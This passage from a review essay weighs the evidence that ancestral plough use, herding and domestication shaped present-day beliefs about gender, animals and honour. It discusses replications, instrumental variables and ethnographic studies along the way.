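Sevilla's p-value for American daughters of immigrants rises from 0.047 to 0.21. It becomes 0.16 for the instrumental-variable estimate of labour force participation and 0.10 for answers to the question about scarce jobs.

This objection is weaker than it looks for the comparison between countries. Sevilla applied the correction to a version of that comparison with a t-statistic of only about 2.1. The headline estimate has a t-statistic of 4.2 and would remain significant after correction, with an adjusted p-value well below 0.001. The correction is also overly strict when outcomes are related, as these are. When reviewing a study of slavery and trust in Africa, Sevilla made no correction for five trust questions because they were so similar. Geography is a much more serious problem for the country comparison than the number of outcomes.

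Sevilla's second point, which weakens the finding more, is that the result for American daughters of immigrants depends on adjusting for income in the parents' country of origin. With the adjustment, a one-standard-deviation increase in that country's plough score goes with a fall of 0.03 standard deviations in the daughters' participation. Without it, the fall is 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

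Adjusting for income can be justified because ploughing countries tend to be richer. If parents from richer countries are more willing to see their daughters work, ignoring income would hide the plough's effect. But income may be a collider, a variable that both the plough and some unmeasured factor influence. For example, if ploughing and early mass schooling both made countries richer, a rich country without a ploughing past is more likely to have had early schooling than an equally rich country with one. If schooling also encouraged women to work, comparing countries of equal income would make the ploughing countries look worse for women even if the plough had no effect on women's work. The data cannot show which account is right, so a result that appears only with the adjustment is fragile.

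In the European comparison, Sevilla could not reproduce the published result on attitudes among children of immigrants, and the estimate changed sign depending on whether the regression included income. That comparison was the most direct evidence that people inherited a belief. Sevilla also could not reproduce the effect on firm ownership.

The review rates the evidence as "weak" for the long-run correlation, "moderate" for a causal effect and "weak" for transmission from parents to children. The "moderate" rating seems too generous, because it is odd to have more confidence in a causal effect than in the correlation it is supposed to produce. The failed overidentification test is another reason to lower that rating.

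### Re-analyses that support the finding

Two later replications reached more favourable conclusions. The original regressions mostly assume that each control has a straight-line effect that adds to the others. Real relationships may be curved, or the effect of one factor may depend on another, as when good soil matters more in a large state. Baiardi and Naghi (2024), in *The effect of plough agriculture on gender roles*, used machine-learning methods that can detect such patterns in the controls. They found a larger negative effect on women's participation than the original study had, so overly simple equations do not explain the result. But adjusting more flexibly for measured factors cannot remove the influence of unmeasured ones, which are the critics' concern.

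*Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality* (Vu 2025) first tested whether a ploughing past reduced paid work for everybody, which would make the finding about labour markets rather than gender. Men's participation was only about 3 percentage points lower in countries with ploughing ancestors, a difference that could be due to chance, whereas women's employment was clearly lower relative to men's. The result for women's employment also held in every year from 1991 to 2022. The result for an index of women's political power was less stable, and was statistically insignificant before the 1970s and after 2008.

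Vu then estimated that an unmeasured confounder would have to be 1.3 to 2 times as strong as all the measured controls together, depending on the version, to explain the whole result. Economists often treat a ratio above 1 as reassuring. However, the benchmark depends on the quality of the controls, and Conley and Kelly's smooth surface suggests that the original controls left out a lot of geography.

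Vu also accounted for geography, using a model in which each country's figures can depend on those of other countries, and more on near ones than distant ones. The plough estimate remained significant, at 11 to 12 points after adjusting for income. This seems to conflict with Conley and Kelly's result, but the two methods make different assumptions. Vu's model specifies in advance how resemblance between countries fades with distance, so its standard errors may still be too small if countries resemble each other in some other way. Conley and Kelly assume less and get a less precise answer. Since they also checked their method against simulated data, theirs is the better guide to how certain the result is. Vu's estimates are still useful as evidence that the size of the plough estimate does not depend on one particular regression.

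### What the folktales add

Vu's most original evidence comes from folklore. The economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue (2021) had used Yuri Berezkin's catalogue of myths and folktales to measure how different peoples portrayed men and women. Their index of male dominance is higher for peoples whose tales more often show men as violent and physically active, and women as dependent and occupied at home. These tales come closer to a record of belief than the Ethnographic Atlas, which records only who did which job.

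Countries whose people descend from plough users have more male-dominated folklore. Vietnam's plough score is 0.87 and the Philippines' is 0.34. Vu estimates that if the Philippines had Vietnam's score, its folklore index would rise from 0.064 to 0.083, an increase of about a third of a standard deviation. The plough's estimated effect on women's work is also much smaller among countries with similar folklore, as we would expect if the plough affects women's work through beliefs.

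This is suggestive, but folktales can't be reliably dated. The stories may have changed after people took up the plough, or they may have portrayed women as dependent before anyone ploughed. Neighbouring societies also borrow tales at least as readily as they borrow tools, so Galton's problem is just as serious here.

Vu went further and used ploughing as an instrumental variable for folklore. This assumes that the plough affects women's work only through the beliefs in these tales, which is close to what Vu was trying to establish. The estimate is also hard to believe, because it implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in male-dominated folklore lowers women's participation by about one and a half standard deviations, and its margins of error are very wide.

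The results for immigrants' children support the thesis less. Vu used surveys from 2017 to 2022 of between 2,885 and 5,846 people, depending on the comparison, in 75 countries who had at least one foreign-born parent. Those with parents from ploughing countries were not reliably more likely to think that men have a stronger claim to scarce jobs. An effect appeared only when Vu allowed it to vary with how unstable the ancestral climate had been. This may reflect a real difference between societies, but researchers who look for an effect in particular groups after finding none overall will sometimes find one by chance.

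The sample was small compared with the original study's, and most of the parents came from countries with high plough scores, so there was little variation to compare. Some evidence also supports the plough finding. González (2025), in *On the origins of time use*, linked ancestral ploughing to how women spend their day and found the same pattern among women born in a single country to immigrant parents.

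### Older than the plough, or newer

Even if the link between ploughing regions and women's work is real, the plough may not have caused it. In 2015 the economists Casper Worm Hansen, Peter Sandholt Jensen and Christian Volmar Skovsgaard proposed that the cause is instead how long people have farmed. They found that women's participation in the workforce is lower today where farming began earlier, even after adjusting for plough use. They suggested two reasons. Farming supported larger families, which kept women busy with children, and cereals need a lot of threshing and grinding, which women did near the house while men worked in the fields.

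This account can explain some things that the plough cannot. Farming reached southern Italy about two thousand years before it reached Denmark, so the account at least predicts a difference within Europe. It also offers a possible reason why women in ploughing societies do less planting and harvesting, which don't require great strength.

The two histories are hard to separate because the regions that farmed first were often the ones that later ploughed, and the Atlas has no dates for most adoptions. The rival account is also just as vulnerable to the problem of the two maps. Farming spread outwards from a few centres, so its starting dates change gradually across whole continents, which is the kind of pattern that produces false correlations.

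In *3 Things I Got Wrong About Patriarchy*, the social scientist Alice Evans objects that many of the important changes came long after the plough arrived. Women in ancient Egypt had equal rights under the law, and Evans dates their seclusion to the centuries after the Arab-Islamic conquests. Minoan paintings on Crete show women in prominent places at public gatherings, but the Greeks who came later avoided even saying women's names in public. In China, men ploughed and women wove long before Confucian teaching confined women to the inner rooms. If societies with the same tools could differ and change this much, a single observation from around 1900 cannot show that the plough determined how they developed.

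Some of these examples are weak evidence. Evans cites naked goddess statues from second-century northern India as a sign that gender relations there were once different, but a statue of a goddess is a poor guide to how families treated their daughters. Religion also doesn't account for most of the modern pattern, since Alesina and colleagues' estimate of the plough's effect fell by only a fifth when they adjusted for it. Still, the Egyptian case is hard to reconcile with any account in which plough farming creates a norm that then simply persists.

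Evans also doubts that farm work raises women's status. In Rajasthan many rural women work but few urban women do, because families who willingly have their daughters work in the family's fields will not let them mix with strangers in town. The Ethnographic Atlas may also exaggerate how much societies differ in who does the work. In Morocco's Atlas mountains, Evans saw women tending goats and leading cattle to water, though the database codes herding among these people as done only by men. If patriarchal societies tended to describe women's work as men's work, the codes would link male farming to male dominance even where women did much of the labour.

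Evans still considers the plough "hugely important". In her account, it made land valuable enough to inherit and to steal, so families organised themselves around sons and guarded their daughters, and later religions endorsed this. That would produce the same correlation as Boserup's theory without depending on who was strong enough to plough.

### What is left, link by link

The first link, from soil to plough, is well supported. Land suited to wheat, barley and rye strongly predicts ploughing, even within continents, and none of the critics disputes this.

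There is good evidence that tillage changed who worked in the fields. Evans's doubts about coding apply to the Atlas but not to Carranza's comparison, which used soil differences within Indian states. Whether this change in work then altered beliefs is much less certain. The folklore is consistent with that, but because it is undated, it is equally consistent with beliefs changing first.

Women work less in countries where people's ancestors used the plough, and the estimated gap stays at roughly 9 to 18 points in most re-analyses that leave the broad geographical pattern in place. It is still unclear whether the plough caused this gap or was merely used in a part of the world that differs in many ways. The evidence from land does not settle the question, because one instrument fails and the other cannot be checked.

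Inheritance from parent to child, the claim that made the study famous, now has the weakest support. The American result depends on an adjustment for income, Sevilla could not reproduce the European result, and Vu found no overall effect in a larger set of countries. The best remaining support comes from the census comparison, in which women with ploughing ancestors were 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than other women in the same district. Broad regional differences cannot easily explain a gap within districts. But a census records whether a woman works, not what she or her family believes, and the ethnic groups in a district may differ in schooling, wealth or the discrimination they face.

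## Domestication and attitudes to animals

Anthropologists have recorded in detail what hunters and herders believe about animals, but they have collected little quantitative data. Research on the plough, by contrast, had plenty of figures on women's work but few good ones on beliefs. No well-known study comparable to Alesina and colleagues' work on the plough links ancestral herding to present-day attitudes to animals.

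The British anthropologist Tim Ingold made the most influential case that hunters treated animals as persons with wills of their own, and that people who took up pastoralism (living mainly from herds of domesticated animals) came to treat them as subordinates. He made it in the chapter "From trust to domination", which first appeared in 1994 and is included in *The Perception of the Environment* (Ingold 2000).

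### The caribou that stands still

When a person chases a reindeer, the animal often stops, turns its head and stares at its pursuer. Biologists explain this as a defence against wolves. The wolf stops too, both animals get their breath back, and the deer gains a head start because it chooses when to run again. A person with a rifle, however, can kill the deer while it stands still.

The Cree of north-eastern Canada, who hunt these animals (called caribou there), have another explanation. They say the caribou is offering itself, out of goodwill or even love for the hunter. When the hunter eats the meat, they believe, the animal's soul is released to put on new flesh. But caribou will not come back to a hunter who has treated them badly by killing more than people need, causing undue pain, failing to share the meat or disposing of the bones carelessly.

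Ingold calls this relationship trust. To trust someone, in this sense, is to depend on them while leaving them free to refuse. If I force a friend to help me, I show that I don't trust him to help willingly, and he may well stop being my friend. Similarly, Cree hunters depend on caribou but believe that trying to coerce the animals would drive them away. But the Ojibwa, another hunting people of Canada, told the anthropologist Irving Hallowell that they also had to be wary of animals and other non-human persons, because appearances could deceive.

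Herders also depend on animals and often look after them with great care, but they decide where the animals go and when to kill them. Ingold compares the herder to the head of a patriarchal household, whose dependants have no say, and calls this relationship domination. Herders' tools include whips, spurs, harnesses and hobbles, which are straps that tie an animal's legs together.

Ingold also compares herding with slavery. Roman writers classed slaves as tools that could speak and cattle as tools that could half speak. In the Sumerian city of Lagash, in the third millennium BC, a temple kept captive women to weave and cows to give milk. It kept the daughters of both to replace their mothers. It castrated the sons and put them to work, the men hauling boats and the oxen pulling ploughs.

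Critics sometimes overlook two of Ingold's qualifications. First, he argues that traditional herders did not see animals as things, since only a being with a will can be dominated, and that industrial farming turned animals into objects. Second, he does not rank trust above domination morally. Ingold also extends the thesis to relations between people, arguing that among reindeer peoples of northern Eurasia, the move from hunting to herding replaced sharing between equals with a hierarchy of herd leaders and assistants.

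Ingold's argument is hard to test because he holds that ways of acting in an environment are also ways of perceiving it. On this view, a herder's use of a hobble is itself evidence of how the herder sees the animal, so herders take a dominating view of animals almost by definition. To find out whether herding changed beliefs, we need evidence of those beliefs other than the herding itself.

### Raising an animal and killing it

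James Serpell, who studies relations between people and animals, offers a psychological explanation of how herding might influence beliefs. In *Factors influencing human attitudes to animals and their welfare* (2004), he proposes that two motives determine most attitudes to animals: affect (how people feel about them) and utility (what people get from them). The two conflict for a livestock farmer, who may help a calf to be born, feed it by hand, learn its habits and then send it to slaughter.

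Hunters kill animals too, and Serpell thinks they also feel a need to justify it. Serpell's chapter *Sheep in wolves' clothing?* (2009) traces hunting rituals to the belief that animals are intelligent and have souls, which is remarkably consistent among recent hunter-gatherers. But hunters seldom know the particular animal they kill. Serpell's *In the Company of Animals* (1986) describes four ways in which farming societies cope with killing animals they do know. Farmers stay detached, for instance by not naming animals meant for slaughter, keep the killing out of sight, describe the animals as stupid or dirty, and blame somebody else.

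On this view, sacrifice is partly a way of shifting blame. Cree hunters deal with the caribou itself, which they believe decides whether to give its life. In a sacrifice, the owner gives the animal's life to a god, and the god's demand justifies the killing. Ancient writers report that at the Bouphonia, an Athenian festival, the people who had killed an ox blamed one another in a mock trial and finally convicted the blade.

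There is some modern evidence for this psychology. In *How Conflicted Are Farmers About Meat?*, Crawshaw and Piazza surveyed 72 British livestock farmers, 99 pet owners who ate meat and 103 who avoided it. Participants felt less conflict about meat if they attributed fewer mental abilities to cows or thought they had no real alternative to eating meat. The farmers were about as attached to their pets as the other meat-eaters, so their detachment from livestock did not reflect a general indifference to animals.

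However, Faunalytics' *Do U.K. Farmers Feel Conflicted About Animal Slaughter?*, a summary of the research, notes that the study did not examine why people became farmers. People who can't bear to send animals to slaughter will probably choose other jobs, in which case farmers' attitudes would differ from other people's even if farming changed nobody's mind. The survey also took place at one point in time, among people who can buy alternatives to meat in a supermarket. It supports Serpell's account of how people live with the conflict, but it cannot show that early herders invented new beliefs to resolve it.

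Food taboos are another reason for caution. Serpell (2011), in *One Man's Meat*, writes that people in most cultures prize meat above other foods, yet meat is also by far the most common target of taboos. The animals people refuse to eat vary unpredictably from place to place. If the way people get their food largely determined how they regard animals, these taboos should be easier to predict.

### Who trusts whom

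An obvious objection to Ingold is that hunted animals run away. *The anonymity of the hunt* (Knight 2012) rejects the idea that hunting is a form of sharing between people and animals. A hunter normally meets a particular deer only once, and kills it if the hunt succeeds, so there is no time to form a relationship with it, whereas a herder may know the same animal for years. The archaeologist Kristin Armstrong Oma likewise argued in 2010 that trust between people and animals developed in herding, where animals let people come close every day.

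Ingold's partial answer is that the hunter has a relationship with caribou as a kind, of which each animal is an instance. This fairly describes what Cree hunters believe, but it means that the trust exists only on the human side. The caribou have no such belief, whereas the habit that critics describe in herds is one that animals really do acquire. The two sides are partly answering different questions, and for a claim about human worldviews, what the hunters believe matters more than whether the caribou share that belief.

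The objection does weaken the other half of Ingold's contrast. If herders live with animals that know them and come when called, daily herding could encourage respect as easily as contempt. In *On the Fringe*, Armstrong Oma (2020) draws on her work with Border Collies to describe how shepherd, dog and sheep must get used to one another early in life before they can work together. She applies this to Bronze Age Scandinavia. At Apalle in Sweden, people ate their sheep, cattle and pigs and threw the heavily butchered bones into pits. They rarely butchered dogs and buried them in separate pits, first at the edge of the settlement and in later centuries beside individual houses. These burials always included a skull.

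Domestication alone cannot explain why the farming community at Apalle gave something like a grave to a dog but not to a sheep. Serpell's two motives fit better, since the dog was useful alive and the sheep dead, but we cannot tell from a burial whether people were expressing affection, gratitude or fear.

Hunters also distinguish among animals. Russell (2026), in *Hunting and Eating Symbols*, notes that even peoples who regard all animals as persons under the skin reserve their most careful rituals for a few species, above all the bear. Russell also finds that hunters in most societies, including farming ones, feel some kinship with their prey, at least when they hunt by stalking, which requires them to think like the animal. This suggests that the attitude comes with the activity, a narrower claim than Ingold's. A cattle farmer who also stalks deer can then hold one attitude toward the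 cattle and another toward the deer.

### Herds that look after themselves

The most detailed challenge comes from Mongolia and Siberia. The anthropologist Natasha Fijn lived with Mongolian herders and concluded in 2011 that they see their relationship with their animals as reciprocal, much as the northern hunters Ingold described do. In *Animal Autonomy and Intermittent Coexistences* (2017), Stépanoff, Marchina and colleagues studied six herding systems across the region and found that herders often control their animals surprisingly little. In some places they used GPS to track people and herds.

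They distinguish five ways of herding, from the least control to the most: leaving animals alone for a season, attracting them to camp, checking on them now and then, watching them all day, and fencing them in. The Eveny of Kamchatka turn their horses loose in a valley in autumn and go looking for them in spring, by which time some stallions have gone wild. The Tozhu of southern Siberia let their reindeer wander for days and lure them back with salt, including from human urine, which they collect for the purpose. Before Soviet collectivisation, the Selkup released their reindeer in summer and tracked them down in autumn, and in bad years they found that every calf had died.

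Many of these herders also tolerate wolves. The Nenets and some western Mongolians consider the wolf the spirits' dog, entitled to a reasonable share of the herd, and peoples from Kamchatka to western Siberia had taboos against shooting wolves. When herders kill their own animals, they often apologise. The Yakut would tell a mare that they had had a bad year. Some Mongolians tell the animal that they killed it by mistake and wish it a good rebirth.

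The apologies are weaker evidence against Ingold's thesis than they seem. Ingold already accepts that herders see animals as beings with wills, so a herder who apologises to a mare does not contradict him. A man who tells a sheep that he killed it by mistake is avoiding the blame, as Serpell describes. A cynic could accuse the Cree of the same thing, since they say that caribou offer themselves to be shot. Ingold knows that biologists may react this way and rejects the charge, but the words alone do not show whether people speak out of respect or discomfort.

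The freedom of the herds is better evidence, because herders lose animals by allowing it. But a family with a lot of land and few workers might leave its reindeer alone whatever it believed about them. And Ingold counts "more subtle forms of manipulation" as domination, which might include using salt to draw reindeer home.

The same argument arises over tools. Anderson, Loovers and colleagues, in *Architectures of domestication*, object to Ingold's reading of the whip and the hobble. They note that in small Siberian forest herds, a reindeer that feels the lasso will often stop without struggling and wait for the herder to walk over, and they see the rope as a means of getting its attention. Anderson (2014), in *Cultures of Reciprocity and Cultures of Control in the Circumpolar North*, describes corrals where herders light smoky fires to keep off insects, so that reindeer want to come in.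 Anderson accepts that force is always part of the relationship but thinks it is a small part. A reindeer that stands still for a lasso may be cooperating or may have learned that struggling is useless, and observers can easily see whichever explanation they already favour.

These studies refute the simple claim that keeping animals leads people everywhere to see themselves as masters, but they do not show what is typical. Stépanoff and colleagues say they are describing tendencies in North Asia, not universal features of herding, and most of the world's herders live in places with fewer wolves, less space and more fences. Within the region, the Tozhu neither guard their reindeer nor hunt wolves, whereas the Eveny, who kept more of the methods that Soviet officials taught, defend their herds with rifles. Since both peoples herd reindeer, herding itself cannot explain the difference, and Soviet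 management is the most likely cause.

### Did sacrifice come before the herd?

Willerslev, Vitebsky and Alekseyev (2015), in *Sacrifice as the ideal hunt*, suggest that people's beliefs led them to tame reindeer. This reverses the order assumed so far, in which people tamed animals and then changed their beliefs.

Their argument begins with the difference between how hunters think a hunt should go and how it usually goes. The animal should give itself calmly, but in practice it often bolts, or a bad shot leaves it to die slowly. A hunter who wants the ideal version has to control the conditions by using an animal that is accustomed to people and will stand quietly while someone kills it. On this account, sacrifice is this ideal hunt. To perform it, people would have had to catch and tame animals, and in the case of reindeer this could have led to herds.

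They cite two rituals as evidence. Hunters in the Amur region of eastern Siberia celebrated a bear festival. Russell describes how the Ainu of Japan and some peoples of north-east Siberia raised bears from cubs, treated them as divine guests, killed them at a feast and displayed the skulls. The Eveny consecrate particular reindeer, each of which they believe protects its owner from harm. In both cases people tame an animal while still regarding the relationship as one of trust.

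The bears are also the main difficulty for the theory, because people raised cubs for sacrifice over many generations without ever producing a domesticated herd. Reindeer live in groups, eat lichen and can pull a sledge, whereas adult bears are solitary and dangerous. Ritual may have given people a reason to start taming animals, but whether a domesticated herd followed must have depended on the species and its uses. In *Domestication as Enskilment*, Losey, Nomokonova and colleagues study harness equipment from Arctic Siberia, some of it about two thousand years old, and argue that people and reindeer learned to work together before selective breeding had changed the animals' bodies.

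Another problem is that the theory relies on similarities between the beliefs of hunters and herders in north-eastern Siberia, but ethnographers recorded those beliefs long after people had domesticated reindeer. Galton's problem applies here too, because herders may have kept their hunting ancestors' ideas, or hunters may have borrowed ideas from herding neighbours, and many families did both kinds of work. Still, if herders did keep the old beliefs, that also counts against Ingold, because people would have changed their technology without changing their worldview.

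### Surveys of wildlife values

The only quantitative evidence comes from modern surveys, most of which concern wild animals. Michael Manfredo, a social scientist at Colorado State University, and his colleagues surveyed 43,949 Americans in 2017 and 2018 to measure two outlooks, domination and mutualism. People score high on domination if they agree that wildlife is there mainly for humans to use, and high on mutualism if they see animals as part of an extended family that deserves care, or even rights. The researchers classed 28% as traditionalists, who scored high only on domination, and 35% as mutualists, who scored high only on mutualism. Another 21% scored high on both, and 15% scored high on neither.

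Mutualism was more common, and domination less common, in states with more city dwellers, higher incomes and more education. An earlier survey covered 12,673 people in 19 western states in 2004. In those states, the share of traditionalists fell by about 6 percentage points over the next fourteen years, and the share of mutualists rose by about 5.

Manfredo and colleagues attribute the shift to modern life. People who no longer raise animals, fear them or need them for food meet them mostly as pets or on screens, and start to think of them as somewhat like people. In 1993, Elizabeth Paul and Serpell found that people who grew up with pets also had more positive attitudes to other animals. If the explanation is right, attitudes to animals respond to daily contact within a few decades, which would count against the view that ancient herding fixed them permanently. But the states differ in many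 ways, people choose where to live, and two surveys fourteen years apart may include different residents.

The surveys can't test Ingold's contrast directly, because approval of hunting counts towards the domination score. A Cree hunter who believes that caribou are persons and that people may shoot them would probably score high on both scales.

In 2016 Manfredo, Tara Teel and Alia Dietsch came closer to testing whether these values persist. They compared people in the 19 western states by ancestry and concluded that American domination values come partly from European Judeo-Christian traditions, an idea best known from the historian Lynn White. But people of European descent also inherited a history of ploughing, cattle farming and state rule, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of religion.

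Research on children suggests that human-centred thinking about animals is learned. In a 2003 study, Norbert Ross, Douglas Medin and colleagues told children that one kind of living thing had an unfamiliar property and asked which others had it too. City children treated humans as the model for other animals. Rural children in Wisconsin did not, whether they were of European descent or Menominee, a Native American people. Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Medin later found that city children did not show this pattern at age three but did by five.

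These experiments concern biology, and a child can know that people are animals and still think people matter more than other animals. Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked about moral worth in two studies published in 2021, with 622 participants in total. Given a choice between saving one person and one dog, about 35% of American children aged five to nine chose the person, compared with 85% of adults. The researchers think people pick up the adult view from society. The difference could also arise because adults better understand what is at stake when a person dies. The domestication thesis would predict that the adult view is weaker among the descendants of hunters, but nobody has shown this.

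### How good is the causal case?

The evidence that domestication caused lasting change in attitudes to animals is weak, and much weaker than the evidence for the plough's effects. Herding obviously changes what people do to animals, since herders have to move them, restrain them and choose which to kill. There is fair evidence that people who raise animals for slaughter find ways to distance themselves from the animals. But the Siberian and Mongolian studies show that herders need not see themselves as masters, and almost no research has tested whether a dominating view persists among people who have given up herding.

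The thesis relies on comparisons between societies that differ in much more than how they get their meat. Some Mongolian herders whisper a Buddhist prayer before slaughter, so their wish for the animal's rebirth may owe more to Buddhism than to herding. The parallels between livestock and slaves come from Rome and Sumer, where people owned slaves and could have made the comparison however they treated their cattle. Ancient states could also have encouraged both slavery and livestock keeping.

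Little evidence survives from before and after domestication, and most of it is bones. At Kotias Klde, a rock shelter in Georgia that people used before farming, hunters ate bears but apparently did not break the long bones for marrow, as they did with hoofed animals. Russell compares this with later hunters' rule that a bear's bones must stay whole so that the bear can regenerate. Such beliefs may therefore be older than herding. A series of sites in one region, dating from the last hunters to the first herders, could show whether people stopped treating a species this way once they owned it, although we would still have to guess at the reasons for the treatment.

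Recent history offers better chances to study whether herding changes how people view animals. In the 1890s the US government shipped reindeer from Siberia to Alaska, where some Inupiat hunters became herders while others did not. Letters, mission records and later interviews might show whether the two groups' views of animals diverged, although the missionaries who ran many of the early herds were also trying to change the Inupiat's religion. Hunters who lost their prey without taking up herding would make a useful comparison. Nautilus' *The Psychic Toll of Severing the Hunter-Prey Relationship* describes research by the anthropologists Eyal Halfon and Ran Barkai on how such losses affect hunting peoples.

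Researchers could conceivably also use an area's suitability for the tsetse fly as an instrumental variable. In parts of Africa the fly carries a disease that kills cattle, and the economist Marcella Alsan found in 2015 that societies in areas better suited to the fly were less likely to keep large domesticated animals. Researchers could test whether the descendants of these societies think differently about animals. The exclusion restriction would be doubtful, because Alsan also found that these societies were less densely populated and less likely to have centralised states. Comparing the children of immigrants would be cheaper, but researchers would have to survey people of herding and non-herding descent about how much an animal's life is worth.

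## Herding, honour and control of women

Researchers have tested herding's effects on how people treat one another much more thoroughly than its effects on how they view animals. Most of this work starts from the facts that herds are easy to steal and that tending them takes men away from home for weeks or months. The risk of theft may have led herders to value revenge, and the long absences may have made men anxious about whether their wives' children were their own.

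### Theft and reputation

Thieves can drive away a whole herd in one night, often far from any court, but they can't carry off a wheat field. They are less likely to target a herd owner known for violent revenge, even if taking revenge would do him more harm than losing a sheep. He also has to respond to insults, because people may conclude that a man who puts up with an insult will put up with a theft. As the psychologist Richard Nisbett explained in the University Record's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*, herders "cultivate a tough image as prevention".

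In a culture of honour, men must answer insults and threats with force or lose respect. According to Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2019), anthropologists, sociologists and historians had described such cultures around the Mediterranean and in the southern United States before Nisbett and Dov Cohen developed a psychological theory to explain them.

### The American South

According to *A History of Violence* (Grosjean 2014), people in the Deep South in the early twenty-first century were three times as likely to be murdered as people in the North. Killings by white people account for most of the difference. Between 1980 and 2007, the rate of white offenders was 2.8 times as high in the Deep South as in the North, while the rate of black offenders was 1.4 times as high. Nisbett and Cohen attribute the difference to the herders from Ulster and the Scottish Highlands who settled the southern backcountry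 in the eighteenth century.

Their best-known evidence comes from three experiments at the University of Michigan, which Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues describe in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*. An accomplice bumped into white male students and swore at them. Northern students took little notice, but southern students were more likely to think the insult had damaged their reputation as men, and their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more. Cohen (1998) notes that southerners may be more polite than northerners when no one has insulted them, which makes sense if they expect others to take offence easily.

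In one study that Nisbett and Cohen report in *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, companies received letters from job applicants who said they had killed someone in a conflict over honour. Southern and western companies sent more understanding replies than northern ones.

These experiments support the claim that southerners and northerners have different norms about insults, although southerners who choose a northern university may not be typical. The experiments don't show that herding caused the difference. The University Record's account of Nisbett's own history also credits English cavaliers, who are another possible cause, and attributes only the Scottish and Irish settlers' tempers to how they made their living.

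Earlier researchers had struggled to find a robust link between southern homicide and either grazing country or particular groups of settlers, but Grosjean found one with Scots-Irish settlers by comparing counties. Where the Scots-Irish (including Highland Scots) made up one percentage point more of the population in 1790, the homicide rate among white offenders is about 25% higher today. The typical killing also fits the theory, because the killer and victim know each other but are not close relatives.

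The link between Scots-Irish settlement and homicide exists only in the South and, more generally, where public institutions were historically weak. Grosjean measured institutional strength by when a county was incorporated and how many newspapers circulated there. Scots-Irish settlement also predicted homicide much better in the early twentieth century than it does now, and among southerners of Scots-Irish descent, older people hold stronger honour values than younger ones. Grosjean concludes that families passed on the honour norm where it was still useful and dropped it as the law became more effective.

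It is less clear that the norm came from herding. England and Scotland had fought over the borderlands for about 250 years, and many of the families who later left Ulster for America came from there. The settlers' ancestors were therefore used to both herding and lawlessness, and either could explain the settlers' violence. A comparison with settlers from a lawless farming region would help separate the two. Grosjean's 2010 draft of *A History of Violence* offers some evidence for herding, since the link was stronger in counties that had many pigs and sheep in the nineteenth century. But more recent studies class pigs as animals that people do not herd.

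The published version uses an instrumental variable that combines a county's distance from a major crossroads on the route to the backcountry with the total number of Scots-Irish migrants, and is unrelated to grazing land. This helps to show that the settlers mattered, but not why they mattered. It holds only if distance from the crossroads did not affect violence in some other way, such as by keeping a county poor or far from courts.

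### Revenge among the descendants of herders

In *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, Cao, Enke and colleagues (2025) tested the idea worldwide. They scored societies in the Ethnographic Atlas by how much of their living came from animals that need pasture. A society that got 40% of its living from animals scores 0.4 if they were mainly sheep, and zero if they were mainly pigs. The average score is 0.14.

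They then matched these scores to about 7,000 present-day language groups and counted the armed clashes in each group's territory between 1989 and 2016. Within countries, a one-standard-deviation increase in ancestral herding was associated with a small increase in conflict of 0.1 standard deviations, or about 0.13 extra clashes over the period. Most of the clashes were small, with a median of two deaths in those involving the government.

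The timing of the clashes is more revealing. A reputation for revenge should deter attacks, so herders' descendants would not obviously fight more. Cao and colleagues found that they fought more only after an earlier clash, not after a peaceful year. The difference was largest in the month after the clash and had almost disappeared by the fourth month. In Africa, where the data include short descriptions of each clash, herding ancestry predicted whether a group had been in clashes described as revenge, but not whether it had been only in other clashes. However, only 1,973 of the roughly 130,000 descriptions mention revenge, and many of the descriptions are very brief.

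Cao and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out unmeasured differences in local institutions, but they doubt that any such difference would fit the whole pattern. Weak courts seem a more plausible explanation than they allow, because people who cannot get justice from a court have more reason to avenge a killing, whatever their ancestors did for a living. But weak courts should also lead to more first attacks, and herders' descendants did not have more of those.

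The survey evidence is weaker. About 74,000 people in 75 countries rated, from 0 to 10, their willingness to punish someone who treated them unfairly, to punish someone who treated others unfairly, and to take revenge. A one-standard-deviation increase in the herding score of a person's district was associated with a 0.07-standard-deviation increase in a combined measure of the three. The link was weakest, and significant only at the 10% level, for the revenge question, which is closest to the theory. When Cao and colleagues allowed for similarities among people in the same country, the link with the combined measure was also significant only at the 10% level, and the link with revenge was not significant. Willingness to punish people who mistreat others could also reflect a sense of justice more than a concern for honour.

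Older sources suggest that the norm is not recent. Across about 1,100 societies, the folktales of herders more often featured violence and revenge. In a sample of 60 societies, herders were more accepting of violence, but mainly against people outside the local community. In the American South, by contrast, the typical honour killing is between acquaintances. Researchers use "culture of honour" for both raiding strangers and fighting a neighbour over an insult, but the two may have separate causes.

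### Absent men and women's chastity

Herders could spend weeks at distant pastures, away from their wives. Becker (2024), in *On the Economic Origins of Concerns over Women's Chastity*, argues that this made men less certain they were the fathers of their wives' children, and that herding societies responded with norms that discouraged women from having affairs. Only men herd in almost 70% of herding societies, whereas only men farm in about 30% of farming societies.

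Becker, who devised the herding score that Cao and colleagues use, linked the score to surveys of more than a million people and compared people of different ancestry within the same country. One outcome is infibulation, the most invasive form of female genital cutting, which narrows the vaginal opening and makes penetration painful. Another outcome rates restrictions on women's movement from 0 to 1, using questions such as whether a husband may beat his wife for going out without telling him.

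Becker's instrumental variable measures how much better the land around a people's historical home suits grazing than crops. The F-statistic measures how strongly the instrument predicts actual herding, and economists usually distrust instruments with values below about 10. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in ancestral herding.

| Outcome | Simple comparison | With grazing land as instrument | F-statistic |
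|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval of abortion | +0.06 standard deviations | +0.14 (not significant) | 1.0 |
| Infibulation | +5 percentage points | +8 points | 2.5 |
| Restrictions on movement | +0.03 on the 0–1 score | +0.07 | 12.0 |
| Unfaithful in the past year | −2 percentage points | −3 points | 10.0 |
| Lifetime sexual partners | −0.03 standard deviations | −0.06 | 10.1 |

The instrument is too weak for any conclusion about abortion or infibulation, and barely strong enough for the last two outcomes, which also rely on what women were willing to tell an interviewer. Women from strict communities have more reason to hide an affair, so some of the difference may come from less honest answers rather than different behaviour.

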